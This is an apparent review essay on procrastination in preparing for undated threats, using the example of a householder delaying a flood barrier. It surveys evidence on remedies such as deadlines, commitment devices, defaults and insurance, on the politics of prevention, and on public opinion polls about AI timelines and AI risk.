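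Recent studies that followed people over time give the mood account less support. In *Directional Asymmetry Without Timescale Dependence*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 2,490 Chinese students, some of whom answered questions daily for two weeks and others at intervals of a month or about half a year. At every interval, procrastination predicted small increases in depressive symptoms, but the symptoms had a negligible effect on later procrastination. The team had expected low mood to lead to procrastination over short periods, and the reverse over long ones.

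These results count against the idea that low mood and delay keep reinforcing each other. They don't refute Sirois and Pychyl, whose account concerns the feeling a particular task arouses. That feeling may last only minutes, while depressive symptoms are broader and last longer. Many of the students also dropped out between surveys, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

*Self-compassion predicts reduced bedtime procrastination through affect pathway*, a survey of 7,174 people, found at each of three points in time that people with more negative feelings put off going to bed more. Such links are hard to interpret, partly because people in a bad mood judge themselves harshly and, as Steel notes, are more likely to say they procrastinate, whatever they do in practice.

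People may also expect a task to be worse than it is. *Breaking Procrastination Down* reports an experiment in which participants rated a task as slightly less unpleasant after working on it than before. The drop was about the same whether or not the researchers had split the task into parts or added rewards. Some of the drop may have been relief at having finished. If the householder does expect the job to be worse than it is, she can't find that out until she starts.

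### "I'll have more time next month"

People may also postpone a task because they overestimate how much free time they will have later. Gal Zauberman and John Lynch reported in 2005 that people expect to have more spare time in the future than they have now, and that they expect a bigger increase in spare time than in spare money. Next month looks emptier than this one mainly because its appointments and small emergencies haven't come up yet.

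This could delay the householder even if she had no present bias. Suppose fitting the barrier today would cost her 100 in money and lost time, but she expects it to cost only 80 next month, when she thinks she will have a free weekend. Adding the expected flood loss of 10, waiting appears to cost 90, so she waits. If the free weekend never arrives, she will make the same calculation again. The difference between time and money also suggests that people will be more likely to put off precautions that take an afternoon, such as clearing a drain, than those they can pay for.

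Steel describes an experiment in which extremely optimistic participants were more likely to delay starting an unpleasant task, because they thought they could still finish before the deadline. People can be optimistic about their time without being optimistic about the threat. For example, someone can be quite sure that a flood will come but wrong about when she will be free to prepare for it.

### Not wanting to know

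All these explanations assume that the householder has the task in mind. She may instead leave the council's letter about flood risk unopened.

Investors provide the best-known evidence of this behaviour. In 2009, Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi reported that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts less often when the stock market was flat or falling than when it was rising, which they called the ostrich effect. Nachum Sicherman and colleagues, including Loewenstein and Seppi, later found that logins to American retirement accounts fell by 9.5% after the market declined. However, Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues found in 2014 that a group of British investors checked more often after both falls and rises, so the effect isn't universal.

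An investor who knows the market has fallen already has a good idea of what her account will show. If she doesn't plan to sell, she may lose nothing by avoiding the exact figure. But a householder who won't look at a flood map loses the chance to protect her home.

Some people avoid medical tests that could confirm a threat they know about. Most people whose parent had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, never take the test that would show whether they will get it too. Each has a 50% chance, and there is no cure, so refusing the test can be reasonable. In a 2017 experiment by Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff, participants could pay to avoid being tested for two types of herpes. They were three times as likely to avoid the test for the type they feared more.

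Avoiding a test seems to conflict with the finding that dread makes many people want to get a loss over with. The difference may be that those people knew the loss was coming, so having it sooner would shorten the wait. A bad test result could instead replace hope with years of dread.

Some people who seem afraid to learn about a threat may be put off by inconvenience, though. In rural Malawi, Rebecca Thornton offered people who had taken an HIV test randomly chosen payments for collecting their results. Only 34% of those offered no money collected them, but even the smallest payment roughly doubled that share. If most of the people who stayed away had been too frightened to know, a small sum would probably not have changed their minds. Present bias is a better explanation for many of them, because walking to the centre took immediate effort and the benefit of knowing came later.

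### Does fear backfire?

Frightened people can put off acting on a threat because there are ways to reduce fear without reducing the danger. The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the best-known theory of this in 1992. In it, people who receive a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If they think not, they ignore the warning. Otherwise, they consider whether anything would work against the threat and whether they could do it. If they think so, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear, for example by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

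A photograph of flooded living rooms should therefore work better on the householder if it comes with the price of a flood barrier and a number to call. The theory may also explain why, in a 1960s experiment, the most frightening film about lung cancer reduced smoking but made viewers less willing to have a chest X-ray. Giving up smoking lowers the danger, while an X-ray might only reveal a cancer too advanced to treat.

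In a meta-analysis published in 2000, Witte and Mike Allen found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could respond effectively. Strong warnings that failed to convince people of this produced the most defensiveness. In a larger meta-analysis in 2015, covering more than 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when messages told people what they could do, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear made these outcomes worse overall.

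A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured behaviour. In the very few that qualified, the threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond.

Fear therefore does not generally backfire. Defensiveness more often weakens a warning's effect than reverses it. Fear probably does little to motivate people who see no workable response. This also fits the British climate experiment described earlier, in which a frightening video made viewers more afraid but no more willing to act.

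### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. For example, a householder worried about her job may seem to have no worry left for the river. Elke Weber helped popularize the idea. Early support came from farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics as they became more worried about the climate, though the political risk had not changed.

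The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test of the hypothesis, because a frightening new danger arrived almost everywhere at once. If the hypothesis were right, worry about climate change should have fallen sharply. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found no such fall.

Matthew Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention in three studies during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change. But people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too, as if anxiety about one danger spread to the other.

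These findings make it unlikely that people have a fixed pool of worry. A limit on attention is more plausible, and it could delay action just as well. Someone who spends her evenings reading about a virus may tell a researcher she is as worried about floods as ever, but not get around to measuring her doorway for a flood barrier. The pandemic is only one case, though, and a threat that makes people anxious in general may affect their other worries differently from something that only keeps them busy, such as a house move.

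### From term papers to floods

Most research on procrastination has studied students with deadlines, but there are some reasons to think the findings apply more widely. Steel found that the relationships he studied did not differ significantly by participants' age or between students and other groups. Even pigeons put off a small amount of work now in favour of much more work later. People can put off saving for retirement for decades, just as they can put off preparing for a flood, although old age is far more predictable.

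But a deadline also increases motivation as it approaches. Thomas Delay finds his essay more attractive each day as the due date gets closer, until he starts. Steel found that as a deadline approached, procrastinators caught up and even did more work than they had intended. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, ten dry years don't bring the next flood any closer. The householder's motivation to buy a barrier therefore doesn't grow with time, and he could delay far longer than any student. It increases suddenly when the river rises, but by then it is too late to order a barrier.

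O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that endless delay is partly a product of their simple model. In real life, they say, deadlines stop it, and so can experience, because someone who has broken the same promise to herself many times may finally stop planning and act. They suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply it to new situations. The lesson is even harder to learn with floods, because a householder who puts off buying a barrier will usually stay dry and still have the $2,000, whereas a student who starts work too late gets a bad mark within weeks.

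This also makes it harder to say who is procrastinating. A student who hasn't started her essay usually expects the delay to leave her worse off. The householder may correctly expect that waiting another year will probably do her no harm, even though waiting leaves her worse off on average. If she decides based on what will probably happen, she may see the delay as a reasonable gamble, and a questionnaire about procrastination wouldn't identify her as a procrastinator.

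To test directly whether people procrastinate on protecting their homes, researchers could follow people who say they intend to do so and record what they do, when they do it and what they say whenever a planned date passes. None of the studies described here did this. The student evidence supports the claim that people delay unpleasant tasks they intend to do, but it doesn't show how much of people's failure to prepare for floods, or for any other threat without a date, is due to procrastination.

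## What gets people and governments to prepare in time?

A householder who means to buy a flood barrier but keeps putting it off may need a way to spread the cost, or an installer who comes unless she cancels, rather than another warning. Researchers have tested remedies like these mainly on vaccination, saving and student work, and the effects have usually been much smaller than the first studies suggested.

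### Do deadlines get things done?

People tend to become more motivated as a deadline approaches, so an obvious remedy is to set deadlines for tasks that have none. For more than twenty years, the standard evidence was a 2002 article by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In its best-known study, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents. Students with weekly deadlines reportedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the end.

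The journal retracted the article on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), on the blog Data Colada, that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up. The reported effect was d = 2.5, larger than the height difference between men and women. Of the 20 students with a single deadline, 18 had the same three scores as another student in the group. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and the results false. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely wrote that his remaining records could not answer the questions raised.

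A failed replication had prompted the investigation. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, gave 124 people a similar proofreading job. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, but the groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or money earned. Even with weekly deadlines, participants handed in only 52% of the documents. With about 41 people per group, the study could have missed an effect smaller than about d = 0.6, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from deadlines.

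Other experiments give little reason to expect deadlines to help. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study that paid people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% when they also had to meet weekly targets. Bisin and Hyndman's *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2020) found that students wanted deadlines but were no more likely to finish with them. Many left the work until just before each deadline and then found that it took longer than they had expected.

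These studies compared several deadlines with one, but the householder has none. In a 2022 study closer to her situation, Stephen Knowles and colleagues invited people in New Zealand to complete a short survey in return for a charity donation, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. People with no deadline were the most likely to respond, and those with a month were the least likely, perhaps because they took a month as a sign that there was no hurry. Ordering a barrier takes more effort than completing a survey, but it seems unwise to assume that any deadline is better than none.

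### Making it costly to back out

If the householder writes "order barrier" under 1 March, she faces no penalty for letting the month pass without ordering it. A commitment device adds a penalty for backing out, or removes the option. For example, she could give a neighbour $200 to keep if the barrier isn't up by then. This addresses present bias, but only if she realises that she has it.

In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered some smokers a savings account that would return their money after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. Of those offered the account, 11% opened one. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they opened an account, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who received no offer, and the difference persisted at a surprise test after a year. If the offer helped only those who accepted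 it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

Wertenbroch argues that people do want commitment devices, even though his own article's results were false, and he cites several field studies in support. But most people in experiments decline to bind themselves, so a council that relied on voluntary commitments would miss most residents.

### If-then plans

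People may also fail to act because they never decided when to do it, or because they forgot. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties the action to a particular moment, such as "If it is ten o'clock on Saturday, I will measure the doorway." The plan is meant to get them to start at that moment without having to decide again.

A 2006 meta-analysis by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, cited in Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), pooled 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found that implementation intentions had an average effect of d = 0.65. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague covered 642 tests and found a smaller average effect of 0.36, or 0.27 for behaviour alone, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*. One correction for publication bias lowered the overall figure to 0.15. Plans therefore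 probably help, but by perhaps a quarter as much as the 2006 figure suggested.

Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, tested the idea on flu shots, which are close to a precaution against a known threat. An American utility company mailed the times of its free flu clinics to 3,272 employees who were over 50 or had a chronic illness. Some letters also had a space for employees to write down when they would go. Nobody collected the plans, so social pressure can't explain the results.

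Of the employees who got the ordinary letter, 33.1% had the vaccine at work. Adding a space for the date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8), or about one extra vaccination for every 24 letters. The effect was small (d of about 0.1), but the extra line cost nothing to print. Adding a space for the date alone raised vaccination by 1.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

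The prompt worked best at sites where the clinic was open for a single day, adding 8 to 10 points. It had no clear effect at sites with several clinic days. Milkman and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the sites may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense if plans mainly prevent forgetting. Employees who forgot a one-day clinic couldn't go the next day instead. The householder can order a barrier on any day of the year, so a plan may help her less than it helped those employees.

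### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. When the default is a precaution, people's tendency to put things off works in its favour. In 2010, Gretchen Chapman and colleagues reported a trial in which some university employees received a flu vaccination appointment they could cancel, while others received an invitation to make one. In the first group, 45% had the vaccine, compared with 33% in the second. This 12-point difference (d of about 0.28) is nearly three times as large as the effect of the written plan, although the two trials involved different workplaces.

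Defaults and planning prompts are both "nudges", changes to how people encounter a choice that keep every option open and barely alter the costs. In 2022, a meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average effect size (d) of 0.43. Two groups disputed this in replies in the same journal. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the corrected average at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and got almost exactly zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

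Some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero. Data Colada objected to averaging such different nudges, since a reworded letter and an automatic pension have little in common. Maier's team agreed in its *Rejoinder*, on Bayesian Spectacles, that these differences are an important issue. Still, the corrections show that anyone choosing a nudge shouldn't expect the effect that journals typically report.

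*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports a separate average effect for each type of nudge. The average for defaults is 0.58, but this comes from only 14 results, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. The average for making a commitment is 0.36, also from few studies.

Large field trials avoid most of the problem, because researchers can obtain results that nobody selected for publication. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos analyzed 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication. The government trials rarely changed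 a default, so they are better evidence about letters and reminders than about defaults.

Later trials of vaccination messages found effects of a similar size. Text messages to nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers raised flu vaccination by an average of 2 percentage points. In a Danish trial of more than 960,000 older people, published in 2023, the most effective of several electronic letters raised vaccination by 0.9 points. Four in five of the Danish participants were getting vaccinated anyway, which left less room to raise the rate.

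Earlier meta-analyses of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change found an effect of d = 0.31 before correction for publication bias. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports no evidence of an effect after adjusting for that bias.

Reminders are therefore worth sending if they cost little to send and the action is easy. Defaults can do more, but only if someone else can take the precaution on the person's behalf. An insurer can renew a policy automatically, and a builder can include a flood barrier in the price of a new house. The owner of an older house would still have to arrange for the doorway to be measured for a barrier.

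### Insurance and loans for people who put things off

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther list six biases that lead people to prepare too little for disasters. They recommend identifying which biases will affect people in a given place, then designing protective measures to account for those biases. The table applies their list to householders.

| Bias | How it might affect her | A remedy that fits |
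|---|---|---|
| Myopia | She sets the full price against the next year or two of benefits | A loan that spreads the cost |
| Amnesia | She drops her insurance a few years after a flood | A policy that runs for several years |
| Optimism | She thinks that a flood won't happen to her | The chance of a flood over thirty years |
| Inertia | She isn't sure what to buy, so she buys nothing | Automatic renewal |
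| Simplification | She thinks about the low odds and ignores the damage | A description of what a bad flood would cost |
| Herding | Her neighbours have no barriers either | Publicity for the neighbours who do |

The list of six biases is more useful as a checklist than as a theory, because after a disaster someone could use it to explain almost any failure to prepare, including a sensible decision not to buy protection.

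Multi-year insurance is meant to keep households from dropping their flood cover. In 2012, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that American households typically kept a flood policy for only two to four years, less time than they usually stay in a home. Under Kunreuther's proposal, the policy would last several years at a fixed price and be attached to the house rather than the owner, so a newcomer who had never seen the river flood would be covered from the first day. Buyers could also compare the risk and the price over the same period.

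Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan reported in 2015 that more people insured against an imaginary hurricane when they were offered two-period cover at a fixed price as well as one-period cover. Real insurers would charge extra for fixing a price without knowing how the risk might change, and it is less clear how many people would pay it.

A loan spreads out the upfront cost. The householder's $2,000 barrier saves her an average of $25 a month. If she borrows the money for twenty years at 5% interest, she pays about $13 a month, so she is better off on average from the start, provided the barrier lasts as long as the loan.

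The loan also makes delay less tempting. In the present-bias model, with b at 0.8, she would put off paying $2,000 unless each month's delay cost her at least $500. For a first payment of $13.20, the limit falls to

13.20 × (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = $3.30

Waiting costs $25 a month, so she signs today. But if the effort of filling in the forms today is as bad for her as losing $87 or more, the immediate burden is back to at least $100, the limit is $25 or higher, and she no longer has a reason to sign now. A lender who wants people to protect their homes should therefore keep the application short. None of the trials described here tested such loans for flood protection.

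### Why is prevention politically weak?

A mayor who builds a flood wall has to raise the money now from people who know they are paying for it. If the river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, the chance of a flood during her four-year term is only about 4%. Even if the river does flood, residents won't see the damage the wall prevented. By contrast, people who receive relief after a flood are grateful and know that the mayor provided it.

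In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They compared this spending with disaster damage and presidential election votes across American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but made no detectable gain from spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

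The $15 figure is probably less reliable than the finding about votes. Healy and Malhotra inferred it from how damage changed in places that had received the money, and those places may have differed in other ways. The National Institute of Building Sciences modelled the benefits of federal grants for reducing disaster damage, and estimated in 2005 that each dollar saved $4 and in 2019 that it saved $6. Preparedness would be a very good investment at any of these rates.

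Later work supports the finding that relief wins votes. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that German aid after the Elbe flood of 2002 raised the governing party's vote in flooded areas by about 7 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election, in 2005, and none remained in 2009. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents who turned down a governor's request for disaster aid. But a study published in 2017 found that Herbert Hoover, who led the relief effort after the Mississippi flood of 1927, still lost support in the flooded counties when he ran for president the next year.

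Voters who ignore preparedness may not be short-sighted. The federal government spent far less on it than on relief, which means many people can't have known about it, and most of the money went to public projects rather than to households. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may be wary of such projects, because they can't easily tell whether a wall was needed or only enriched the contractor. If this is the main reason voters ignore preparedness, they need trustworthy information about what a project is for, and lectures about the long term won't help much.

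### Protecting the ozone layer

Governments have sometimes acted early despite these incentives. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Much of the harm would be skin cancer that appeared decades later, in people all over the world. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely. According to a United Nations assessment released in 2023, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

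A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. This made it clear who was responsible, and governments didn't have to change the habits of everyone who owned a refrigerator.

Substitutes were only partly ready. Manufacturers could easily use other gases in spray cans, and the United States had banned CFCs from most of these cans in 1978. Replacements for refrigerators were still in development, and DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce them in about five years if regulation created a market. Even so, American officials estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By their estimates, cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same.

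The threat had no natural deadline, so the negotiators set dates in the treaty. They backed these dates with restrictions on trade between members and countries that stayed out.

The ozone layer was already damaged by the time countries agreed to limit CFCs. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, which gave the public something to picture, although researchers had not yet established that CFCs were the cause. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, 13 years after the first warning but before most of the skin cancers it was meant to prevent would have appeared.

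Conditions were different for the year-2000 software fault. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The date was fixed, and each organisation was responsible for its own computers, but there was no cheap substitute. Programmers had to check enormous amounts of old code, at a cost commonly estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cheap substitute therefore isn't essential when the date is certain and the owners expect to bear the losses themselves. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in some countries that had done much less work, and people still disagree about how much of the money was wasted.

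## Do people see AI risk as distant, and does that affect what they want done?

The year-2000 fault had a fixed date, but nobody knows when, or whether, artificial intelligence (AI) will replace most workers or escape human control. Many Americans expect human-level AI within a few years, and most say AI is developing too fast, although people might be expected to leave a threat with no date to the next generation. Telling people that human-level AI will arrive sooner has done little to change what they want governments to do.

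### When do people expect human-level AI?

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent put the chance of this at 54% by 2028 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the same method as an earlier survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

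*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports even shorter expectations from a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Among people who didn't answer "never", the median guess was five years for human-level AI, five for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and two for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI. Participants saw no definition of AGI, so many probably guessed what it meant.

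Swedes seem much more sceptical. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people in 2024, and 72% of those who answered the question said AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. The researchers' summary says that people expect AGI to be more than 20 years away, but only 5% chose that answer. Among the 28% who thought AI would reach that level, the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

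| Survey | What people forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economic tasks | Median 54% chance by 2028 |
| US, 2023 | Human-level AI | Median five years, excluding "never" |
| Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% within ten years, 72% never |
| US, 2025 | "Expert-level" AI | 49% within two years |

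The 2025 figure comes from *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, reports a sample of 2,000 adults in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute describes the 49% as a majority, but it is less than half.

### Why do the surveys disagree?

The Swedish question set a very high standard, because a machine could outperform most people at most tasks and still be unable to do every job, including those that need skilled hands. Wording also strongly affects experts' answers. In a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues describe, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116, although the two questions are about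 very similar achievements.

The public gave earlier dates than researchers, whose survey had described machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that differing definitions explained the gap, citing a pilot survey in which Americans gave similarly early dates under another definition. However, that definition only required a computer to match "the intelligence of an average human being", so the pilot doesn't settle whether definitions explain the gap.

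Some people may also expect human-level AI soon because they think AI is already close to that level. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, slightly more Americans rated AI better than the average human at thinking than rated it worse, and another 25% rated the two about the same. Someone who has seen a chatbot write a good essay could reasonably rate AI this highly without expecting robots to replace nurses.

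The answer format also affects the results. Swedes had to say whether a development would happen, so someone who gave it a 40% chance would probably have said no. Americans in 2018 gave percentages, and some may have said 50% because they had no idea. The median American in Anthis's research expected AI with feelings such as happiness or suffering within five years. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by contrast, the median member of the public gave only a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2050, the same as the median AI researcher.

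When the question is precise, the public can even expect AI progress to come later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

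The public's answers to that survey also weren't very consistent with each other. In April 2026, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected this to double to three hours by the end of the year. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half more doublings, but the public's median date for reaching eight hours was more than ten years later. Many people probably don't have a settled timeline in mind and work out a new answer for each question.

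The Swedish survey suggests that people who don't expect harm from AI tend to think of it as unlikely rather than far off. About 59% said AI would never cause a major rise in unemployment, and only 2% said it would do so more than 20 years from now. Of those who expected a rise, about two thirds expected it within ten years. Uncontrollable superintelligence seemed more distant to people, with about a third of those who expected it putting it more than 20 years away, but twice as many people said it would never happen as said it would. The yes-or-no question probably exaggerates this tendency, because people couldn't answer "possibly, but not soon".

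### Did opinion change in 2026?

By the autumn of 2026, some AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Much of the apparently large increase since Anthis's 2023 survey, in which 49% said "too fast", may come from how the two polls treated undecided people. In 2023, 19% said they weren't sure, while the three answers in the 2026 poll add up to 99%. Among people in 2023 who gave an opinion, 60% said "too fast".

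The evidence of growing fear about human survival is stronger, though this comparison isn't exact either. In 2023, 52% of Anthis's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A "potential threat" is less extreme than the end of the human race, so more people might say it concerns them even if nobody had become more afraid.

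The events of that summer can't explain all of the change in opinion. An earlier edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found in March that views of AI were becoming more negative and that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. Polls like this don't make people choose between goals. When Americans had to rank human extinction against other issues, it seemed a much lower priority.

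### Does an earlier date change what people want?

The most direct experiment is in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

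The forecasts covered jobs ranging from software engineering to teaching and nursing, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their worry about job loss. They also said how much they supported policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

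Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried or increase their support for any of these three policies. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the group that hadn't. The forecast readers were more concerned about unemployment but wanted the same policies. The university's account says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the paper's abstract.

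Of the three forecasts, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible. This is plausible, because believing the 2026 forecast in March 2024 meant believing that AI could replace teachers and nurses in less than three years. But the researchers didn't test how credible people found each forecast, and the 2030 forecast had no significant effect either.

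Chance could also explain the result. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference from the control group would have to reach about d = 0.11 to be significant. Nearly identical effects of 0.12 for 2060 and 0.10 for 2026 would have produced the same pattern, with only the first being significant. To show that the later date worked better, the researchers would have to compare the 2060 and 2026 groups directly.

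The experiment is good evidence that announcing an early date doesn't change policy preferences much. It is weaker evidence about people who believe the date is early, because the forecasts barely changed participants' estimates of when job losses would happen. Similarly, climate messages often fail to make the threat feel much closer. An early date might also seem more believable now than in 2024, because many people say AI has developed faster than they expected.

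Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, described in *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Information about a person's own risk may have more effect. In an experiment published in 2022, telling workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. The effect came mostly from workers whose risk was higher than they had thought. They became no more likely to plan on retraining or changing occupation, but they said they were more likely to join a union.

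Whether people expect AI to be good or bad may matter more than when they expect it. In the 2018 survey, views on whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity correlated at 0.69 with support for developing it. Only 27% opposed developing it, even though the median respondent thought it more likely than not to arrive within ten years. In 2023, when Americans also expected advanced AI soon, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Some of this difference must come from wording, since 41% of people in 2018 were neutral or didn't know, and AI that is smarter than humans sounds more threatening.

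### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws concern away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis would predict such a shift.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect people's concern about its risks. Their three preregistered experiments, with 10,800 people, were published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

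This is good evidence that warnings about extinction don't reduce readers' concern about present harms. It doesn't show whether newspapers and parliaments can give attention to both, and debating extinction leaves politicians less time to discuss biased software. Research on climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic found a similar difference between worry and attention.

The 2026 polling also suggests that worry about extinction has not replaced nearer concerns. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said its September poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

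### Do people expect AI to take other people's jobs?

In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the total number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected an increase, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. By contrast, in the 2018 survey reported in GovAI's *Trend across time*, Americans did not seem to think that automation would disrupt the labour market more than it had in the past. Attitudes to AI more broadly worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

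People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own work than on jobs in general. In Pew Research Center surveys in 2024, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but only 32% of workers expected it to mean fewer opportunities for themselves in the long run. In a separate 2024 survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, more expected technologies such as robots and AI to improve their own safety, pay and autonomy than to harm them. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports that workers who felt valued by their employers were among the most positive.

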